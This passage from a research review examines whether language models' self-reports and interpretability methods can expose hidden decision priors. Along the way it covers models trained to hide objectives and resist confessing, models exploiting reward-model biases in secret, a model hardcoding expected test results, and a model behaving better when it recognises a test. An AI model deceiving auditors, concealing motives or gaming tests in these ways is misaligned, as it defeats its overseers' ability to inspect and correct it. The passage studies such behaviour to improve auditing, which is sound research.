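| Trained preferences, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The third row shows results for models that were given correct reports for half of the characters and asked to report the weights of the other half. Their accuracy was close to the highest correlation observed in people, about 0.80.

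The original models' reports hardly correlated with the trained weights, which rules out common sense as the main explanation for the second row. This doesn't show that the models introspect, because an observer with the same choices can also estimate the weights, as the researchers did with their regression. Training on choices might also have taught the models to produce matching reports without drawing on whatever drives the choices. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect.

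To test whether a model's reports are *grounded*, meaning that they arise from the process they describe, Atkinson and colleagues ran a similar experiment on open models, mainly Qwen3-32B, and examined their internals. Early in training, Qwen's choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in the same run, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had received no training on reports. Smaller Qwen models learned the choices about as well but didn't learn to report them accurately.

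The researchers then trained 32 pairs of adapters (small sets of extra parameters), each on the preferences of one new character. They added one adapter in each pair to the early version of Qwen and the other to the late version. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average cosine similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

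They also switched on only the parts most important for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share. This is better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone because it suggests the same stored information drives both the choice and the report. However, the similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet establish whether a particular model's reports are grounded.

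### Two causes of a false report

A model may misreport what swayed it because the information never reaches the computation that produces the report, or because it has the information and leaves it out. These failures can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies.

The early version of Qwen seems to have lacked access to its own preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained parameters layer by layer, these preferences appeared to depend on layers five or six positions later than in the accurate version. They suggest that the information arrived too late for the parts of the model that put knowledge into words. They also trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, which forced the preferences into earlier layers. The model then reported its weights much more accurately than when they had trained later layers as well. Rewarding candour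 would not help a model that lacks access, so developers would have to change how it stores its preferences or read them by other means.

When a model mentions a cause in its reasoning but not in its answer, omission is a plausible explanation. Young searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought and 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which may draw on some of the same data, found that 55.4 percent of 10,506 influenced responses mentioned the hint only in the reasoning and 0.5 percent only in the answer. Young describes this as suppression, but his prompt asked the models to select one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. A keyword match also doesn't show that the model recognised the hint's influence.

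*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) isolates omission better by inserting a reason into the model's own chain of thought, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. If the model then leaves Einstein out and gives some other explanation, that explanation omits a reason that was in the text the model could read.

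Instructions or training might get a model to disclose more of what it knows, but simply asking it to is not reliable. Gema and colleagues told their models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference in unacknowledged tailoring between tool output and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that unacknowledged tailoring in response to user messages increased.

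A probe can't show which failure has occurred. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before any reasoning predicted the use of hints as well as a monitor did after reading the whole chain of thought. The information was decodable, but the model may not have been able to use it in a report. If a little training improves a model's reports, that is somewhat better evidence that the model already had access to the information, though the training may have created that access.

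### Can training make reports of natural priors trustworthy?

The last two rows of Plunkett and colleagues' table are the most relevant to priors that nobody deliberately trained into a model. In those rows, the models chose for 100 new characters whose preferences they had not been trained on, for example deciding which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reports about the original characters made the models' reports about the weights behind these new choices much more accurate, so the models had learned more than the specific answers in their training.

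It is too early to trust such reports, mainly because common sense could explain them. A model may base both its choice and its report on what it thinks most people in Valjean's position would want. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this is why most of their models reported their weights better than chance before any fine-tuning. Random weights ruled out this explanation for the trained preferences, but Plunkett and colleagues report no comparable control for the untrained ones. The choices also reflect the models' beliefs about other characters, which may be easier to report than the models' own leanings.

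A high average correlation can also hide the error that matters most. Suppose a hiring model's decision weights are 80 for experience, 60 for skills, 40 for education, 20 for references and −60 for a career gap. It reports the first four correctly but gives the gap a weight of 0. The correlation between reported and actual weights is 0.94, yet the report is wrong about the one prior that an inspector would want to know about. Common sense is least useful for unexpected or unwelcome priors like this one.

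Training a model to report what swayed it also requires correct answers. Researchers can provide them for weights they have planted or measured, but the training may not carry over to priors they don't know about. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that training a model's reasoning to score better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others.

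A proper check would first measure the model's natural weights from controlled choices, as Kireyev did with hotels, in kinds of decisions that the report training left out. A near-identical model with access to the same choices would then try to predict those weights, to test whether the original model's reports contain anything an outsider couldn't work out. Weights that depart from common sense would be the most informative.

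Researchers would also need to change the prior and see whether the report changes too. Fine-tuning alone is not ideal, because it could alter the choices and the reports separately. Steering or patching the representation behind the choice would be a better test, provided the intervention doesn't also directly change the report's wording. Until reports pass such tests, they are more useful as hypotheses about a model's priors than as evidence of them.

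## What can interpretability methods read, and when do they mislead?

Researchers can check a model's report of what influenced its decision by examining the computation that produced the decision. The shallowest methods only relate the output to the input. Deeper ones read the network's internal activations, swap them between runs, or interpret individual neurons.

### Attribution maps

An attribution method assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method uses the gradient ∂s/∂x_i, the rate at which the model's score s changes with feature x_i. This comes close to measuring salience, but only for tiny changes. Suppose a hiring model deducts half a point for each month of a career gap, up to six months, and nothing for further months. For a candidate with a 12-month gap, the gradient is zero because a thirteenth month makes no difference,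 but the candidate would score three points higher without the gap.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, compare a model's score with and without each feature. The method adds the features one at a time in every possible order, records how much the score changes when each is added, and averages each feature's changes over all the orders. Suppose another model deducts three points in total from anyone with a career gap, no degree, or both. For a candidate with both problems, whichever is added first gets −3 and the other gets 0, so each averages −1.5. The values add up to the whole deduction, which is part of the method's appeal. But removing only the gap wouldn't change the score, because the model would still deduct three points for the missing degree.

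Heat maps have exposed real shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used them in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* to discover that a classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag on many of the horse photographs. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the car a horse. This test makes the finding convincing, because a plausible heat map can have little to do with what a network has learned.

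In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps reflect a network's training by replacing its parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that reflects training should change a great deal. Maps made from plain gradients did, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the later layers were random. They still outlined the object, much as an edge detector would without any training.

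A map that passes this test may still not show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is *linear* if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method that accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a rich enough class of functions, such as typical neural networks. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attributions can't reliably predict the direction of the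 change better than by random guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose a candidate with ten years of experience scores 2 and the baseline, no experience, scores 0. Completeness requires the attribution to be +2. In one model, the score might keep rising with more experience, while in another it might peak at eight years and be falling by ten. The attribution is the same for both, so it can't show whether another year would raise or lower the score. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that attributions mislead about most networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues instead suggest deciding what you want to know, changing the input accordingly, and running the model again. The shopping and hotel experiments described earlier used this approach.

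### Controls for a probe

A probe on a hiring model's activations might predict rejections with 90 percent accuracy before the model has written any reasoning. Researchers would have to rule out several more ordinary explanations before treating this as evidence of an evaluative prior.

One possible explanation for the probe's accuracy is that the application's text gives the decision away. To test this, we can train a second classifier on the text alone. If the probe is 90 percent accurate and the text-only classifier reaches 88 percent, the activations account for only two points of the probe's accuracy. The text-only classifier needs to be strong, because almost any probe would look impressive next to one that only counts words. This control changed the conclusion of Mendi and Bent's study of when an assistant should speak.

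The probe may also be fitting noise. If each activation vector has 5,000 numbers and the researcher has only 400 applications, a linear classifier can almost always separate them perfectly, however they are labelled. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore uninformative. The researcher can also check the test examples by training a probe on shuffled labels, the baseline described earlier. This probe should score about 50 percent on new applicants. A much higher score suggests a leak between the training and test sets. For instance, both sets may contain versions of the same application, which would let the probe succeed by recognising the applicant.

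A probe that passes these checks may still have learned something narrower than a preference. If all the training applications were for nursing jobs, it might detect a phrase that nurses with career gaps tend to use. Testing it on engineering jobs would reveal this. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe performed well in this kind of test. Changing the persona is another useful test, because a high score on a harmful task meant something different when Gemma was playing a villain.

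Finally, the researcher has to test the probe by intervening on the model. A probe can do well on other tests and still fail this one, as Gilg and colleagues' probe did on Qwen. When the probe reads activations partway through a chain of thought, the researcher also needs to check that it isn't just detecting the next word.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of auxiliary network that Tiwari and colleagues used, needs no labels. It turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths f, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild h from them by adding up one direction d per feature:

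ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so that most strengths are zero for any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

An autoencoder trained on this objective can miss a prior. Suppose a concept is present with strength a along a direction of length 1 that doesn't overlap with any other. The best value of f minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a concept of strength 1 is recorded as 0.8, and a concept of strength 0.15 is recorded as zero. Whether a concept is recorded depends on the size of its component, regardless of its effect on the decision. Later layers may respond strongly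 to a small component, as in the attention example, where the item with the least weight had the most influence, so the autoencoder could discard the component that changed the decision.

Sparse autoencoders have had some success on reward models. *SAFER* (2025) trained them on a reward model's activations and ranked the features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers in safety data. It then used the ranking to select which training comparisons to corrupt or clean up. Corrupting a small number made the resulting model less safe, and cleaning up a small number made it safer, which suggests that the features tracked something the reward depends on.

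Simple probes do at least as well as sparse autoencoders for properties that researchers can already label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes across more than 100 datasets, including under conditions that should favour the autoencoders, such as little data, noisy labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's overview of the field, describes a broader disappointment in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

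There is also less reason now to think the extra network is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's, and they trace computations through the neurons directly. A sparse autoencoder can still suggest features that nobody was looking for, which a probe can't do. But a feature suggested as a prior needs the same controls as a probe. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment shows why, since removing features aligned with truth mostly pushed Gemma towards answering "False".

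### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find where in a network activations affect the output. They run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, save the activations from one run, and copy some of them into the other run at a chosen layer and position. If the output changes, the copied activations differ from the ones they replaced in a way that affects it.

Take two job applications that are identical except for a career gap. The model gives the one without the gap a score of +1.0 and the one with the gap −1.0. The researcher reruns the application with the gap, but at layer 5 replaces the activations on the relevant line with those from the other run, and the score rises to +0.6. The usual measure is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

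(patched − with gap) / (without gap − with gap) = (0.6 + 1.0) / (1.0 + 1.0) = 0.8

Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the information is at each stage. Huang and Chang used this kind of patching to infer where their network keeps its count, and Gilg and colleagues used it to infer where Gemma gathers its choice.

Patching in only one direction can miss a real cause. Suppose two attention heads each detect the gap, and the model rejects the candidate if either one does. Copying one head's output from the run without the gap into the run with it changes nothing, because the other, redundant head still triggers the rejection. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time this way would conclude that neither matters. Patching in the opposite direction shows that both matter, since either head alone now causes a rejection. If the model instead rejects only when both heads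 detect the gap, patching a single head changes the decision in the first direction but not in the second.

Patching also transfers every difference between the two runs. If the application with the gap is also one line longer, the patch transfers the length too. Gilg and colleagues therefore repeated their patching with unrelated tasks and found that part of the signal reflected only the position of the preferred task.

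### Reading what a model could say

Patching locates a difference but doesn't describe it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, a method that translates activations into words. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. This one records how much each number in the last layer would change if each number at layer ℓ changed slightly. The change can show up at the same position t or at any later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text:

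J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by an activation vector and then applying the model's last step, which turns vectors into token scores, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. Because J is an average across prompts, the list reflects the activation's general effect rather than its effect in one prompt. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and treats every layer as if it were the last, which works less well in earlier layers.

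Each word in the vocabulary now has its own direction, but only about 25 of these directions are active above chance at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the activations that can be built from so few directions. They compare it with the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory on which information becomes consciously accessible when many brain processes can read it. They compare only function and take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

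In one test, the model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows the word "spider" in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced only the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated intermediate step produced the answer that matched the replacement in 70 percent of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

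In another test, which comes closer to valuation, the prompt states that the model's last choice, A, made it either happy or sad, and the model has to decide whether to repeat that choice or switch. The prompt names both strategies, but only the one that fits the outcome appears strongly in the lens output. Swapping the two strategies in the J-space flipped the choice in both directions. In this case, the lens shows the decision before the model states it, and the swap shows that the model uses the representation the lens detects.

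The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations, yet it strongly influences the model's answers in tasks like these. Gurnee and colleagues built an ordinary probe for the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions and split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. Swapping it changed the answer to the expected one 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the much larger remainder. When the researchers held the relevant J-space components fixed, so that the remainder couldn't act through them, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent. Most of what a probe picks up may therefore have little effect on the answer in this kind of task, which is one reason a more accurate probe isn't necessarily a better steering vector.

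### Would a silent prior show up?

The lens detects what a model is disposed to put into words. An evaluative prior may never take verbal form, and several of Gurnee and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the lens could miss such a prior.

In one experiment, the model reads a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The swap changes the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it is asked to name a famous author in the passage's language. But the model still writes fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appears in the lens at similar rates in both tasks, so a word can appear there without affecting what the model does.

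A test with line lengths shows the opposite failure, in which the model can act on a quantity that the lens doesn't show. The model has to track how many characters a line holds to break lines in the right place. While it continues the text, no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line breaks. When someone asks for the length of a line, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65.

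A prior against career gaps could work like line breaking, and simple evaluations may too. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, barely changed how well the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, but it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space. Most learned priors are presumably well practised, since training applies them to many examples.

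The lens can reveal a conflict with some of a model's preferences even when the output doesn't show it, although it doesn't identify the preference. The researchers took pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and wrote the model's less preferred option into its reply as if the model had chosen it. The word "BUT", in capitals, then appeared strongly in the lens, much more so than after a wrong fact or in the same model before post-training. The model almost never expressed this objection in its reply, and it went on to argue for the inserted option in 88 percent of cases.

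It also picked up an assessment that influenced behaviour. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared while Sonnet 4.5 read a version of the blackmail scenario. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without intervention, and in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for about 27 such words. Recognising the test therefore contributed to its good behaviour but was not the main reason, since it still declined in the other 167 runs.

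The result most relevant to hidden priors comes from a model that other researchers had trained to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and to keep this secret. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words, even on prompts as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?". The lens never showed either word in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

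This test of the lens is weaker than it looks, because the model had been taught about the biases as beliefs and so had words for them. A prior that grew out of millions of small corrections may have no such words. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which two words to count, whereas an inspector who didn't know the objective would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant". A second model was trained to cheat on programming tasks, but it first learned from documents describing the cheats. Those documents alone were enough to make words like "fake" and "secretly" appear in the lens, so the words may come largely from what the model had read. Later reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, so it probably also reflects some of the disposition to cheat.

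The method also assigns directions only to single tokens, so reading a two-word phrase like "career gap" requires an extension. In the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise. Because J is an average over contexts, effects that point in different directions can cancel. If a component pushes the model towards "reject" for some jobs and equally strongly away from it for others, its average effect is zero, even if its effect in each case is large.

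A direct test would use Gurnee and colleagues' method to split Gilg and colleagues' preference vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Researchers could steer with each part at the same strength, then repeat the steering with the J-space held fixed. If the remainder still changed the model's choices, the preference would be influencing them through something the lens can't show.

### Are single neurons readable?

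The lens starts with words and matches them to directions, but one can also start with the network's smallest working parts, its neurons. A neuron in an MLP multiplies the incoming vector by its input weights, passes the result through a simple function to get a number m, and adds m times its output direction to the residual stream. For years most researchers believed that neurons were too *polysemantic* (responsive to several unrelated things) to interpret. The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition.

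Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped establish this view but now disputes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. His main example is a neuron in an early image classifier that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are better evidence than the label alone, because people can nearly always find a description that fits a handful of images, but a wrong description should fail on new ones.

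Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron's role repeatedly extends to related things. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron can be active in a positive or negative direction, and each direction is called a *pole*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

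As thezvi points out, these figures are not a like-for-like improvement on the much lower 2023 figure that press reports have set beside them. The criteria differ. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent. Cammarata now judges that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is in the judgment, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if most of its activity consists of weak responses that the meaning doesn't predict.

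Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*). He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worries, as the Hindustan Times paraphrases him, that understanding part of a neuron's function doesn't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active alongside one for socks.

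Nanda's objection is hard to dismiss for learned priors, because the offshoots that Cammarata treats as minor may be what an inspector needs to find. A neuron whose main job is to detect unreliability might have a small offshoot for career gaps, and an accurate label for its main job would not reveal that prior. A prior can also be spread across many neurons. Thirty neurons with harmless labels, each lowering a candidate's score by 0.1, would together lower it by three points. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2 to 4 percent were unexplained, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

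Cammarata argues that mapping a whole network may be easier than extracting one fuzzy concept such as deception, because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours. A full map would let researchers add up the thirty small contributions. He calls the suggestion that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative", and a technical companion paper was still to come when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

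A neuron labelled with a feeling may only detect that feeling in a text. Cammarata, for example, describes a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain works out better than the expensive alternative, and says that neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common his team has found. A neuron like this would count as evaluative in Gilg and colleagues' sense only if its activity changed when the model's own preference changed and the text stayed the same.

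Some researchers look for several functions in a neuron instead of one main function. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups and explains each group separately. This could reveal a secondary function that a single label hides, if the texts that show it activate the neuron strongly and appear in the sample.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, which needs no sample texts because it works on a model's parameters alone. It projects a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, and measures the scores' kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. It then rotates the weights to find the directions with the highest kurtosis, where a few related tokens dominate. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. ROTATE never runs the model, so it can't miss a direction for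 lack of the right text. But it looks for directions that favour particular words, so it could miss a prior that isn't tied to particular words, as could the Jacobian lens.

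## Can an audit find a prior nobody disclosed?

Most of the methods above work best for someone who already suspects a particular feature. To test a hiring model for bias against career gaps, a researcher can add a gap to a few hundred applications and count how many decisions change. An auditor doesn't know which feature to vary, so they first have to find candidates.

An audit has too many candidate features to test carelessly. If it tested 1,000 features that have no effect, about 50 would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. A stricter test removes most of these false alarms but needs more data to detect a real effect. If two features matter only in combination, the audit has to consider nearly 500,000 pairs among the 1,000. It can also miss tendencies that appear only in rare contexts. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a tendency, 500 random prompts have a 61 percent chance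 of missing it.

### Planting a tendency to find

An auditor who finds nothing may have examined a model with no hidden tendency or may have searched badly. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposes *auditing games* to tell these cases apart. One team trains a hidden tendency into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model in this game learned to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, as did the secretive model that Gurnee and colleagues examined with the Jacobian lens. Its training began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes,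 but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of odd habits, not just notice some of them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the undisclosed prior. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that interpretability tools made success possible in these earlier experiments by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. A developer auditing its own model can search that data, but outsiders usually can't.

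People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that can start over as often as needed. It won the same game in 13 percent of runs, and interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to its wins. In single runs, the investigator tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

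### Which tools help an investigator?

Tests on a single model with a single objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrate it and half from invented documents that describe it.

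Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. The milder method had models imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. The researchers report that without this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9 percent. KTO reduced both figures to 2 percent or less.

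The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right. The table shows how often it won, averaged over all 56 models.

| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
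| Chat and writing the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and choosing how the reply begins, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Each uses a second model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the target's responses at once. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

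The investigator exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic by having the target write the user's side of a conversation. The target kept inventing users who said they worked there, so the investigator knew what to test. With this method, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder concealment training, but it rarely found it by chat alone.

Tools that read activations helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with milder concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On one of these models, which was sceptical of AI regulation, features from a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. On models with stronger concealment training, tools that read activations made the investigator slightly worse on average.

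Several tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One tool let it have the target continue raw text, but when it had to write the prompts itself, it never tried this in two-thirds of runs. Steering towards honesty made targets admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Another target was a model that cheats by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the investigator concludes the *tool-to-agent gap*. A more capable investigator might narrow it.

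The results in the table also depend on how well the researchers built each tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the honesty steering with a redesigned version and reports success rates of about 83 to 91 percent on the document-trained models. On the same models, the original tool achieved 35 to 39 percent, and an investigator without steering achieved 42 to 44 percent. The test left out the conversation-trained models, which are harder to audit.

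### Translating activations into English

A list of features still needs interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) to write a description instead. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and outputs its own estimate ĥ of the original vector. Training tries to minimise

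average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets more reward for those that lead to a smaller error.

The two copies could develop a private code during training, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets, focusing on what a language model would need to track at that point in the text, and trained both copies on pairs of activations and summaries. They measured success by the share of variance in the activations that the reconstructions explained, where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

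This objective, like a sparse autoencoder's, gives little reward for capturing a small component of the activations, even if that component determines who gets an interview.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model that had learned about the fictional Oxford study, using an investigator built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the verbaliser over the response, and the verbaliser's output described the addition as a known bias of reward models. The NLA's own training text contained nothing about the study, but its two halves started as copies of the target and so inherited what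 the target had learned about it.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the investigator found. It mainly helped the investigator connect a habit it had already noticed to the motive behind it. This is a serious limitation for discovering unknown priors, because each habit is itself a prior. The results also depended on the layer: an NLA trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. When the investigator could only search the pretraining documents, it found the fictional study almost at once, and adding the NLA did not help.

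### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate behaviour that nobody had planted. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the response began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would eventually use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

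The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The model had apparently learned to give great weight to faint hints about a user's native language, which is a natural case of misplaced salience. However, the auditors started from a visible symptom, and they might never have noticed a subtler tendency.

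NLAs also suggest that Opus 4.6 recognises tests more often than its text shows. The researchers took explanations at 50 random positions in the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as test-aware if any explanation indicated that the model recognised a test. By that measure, the model showed awareness on 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although it never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 percent on ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

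These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each explanation had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as test-aware because of false alarms alone. The method can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In the blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, partly because 50 positions cover so little of a long response. Even explanations taken right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

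Nobody can directly check what the model represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure moves in the expected direction. Steering the model towards representations of being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations in that experiment, though several differences were within the noise. They conclude that researchers can use the measure to compare conditions, but not to determine how strongly the model suspects a test.

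### Reconstruction and truth

The training objective doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable, and NLAs do invent details. For example, one explanation described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several checks on the explanations:

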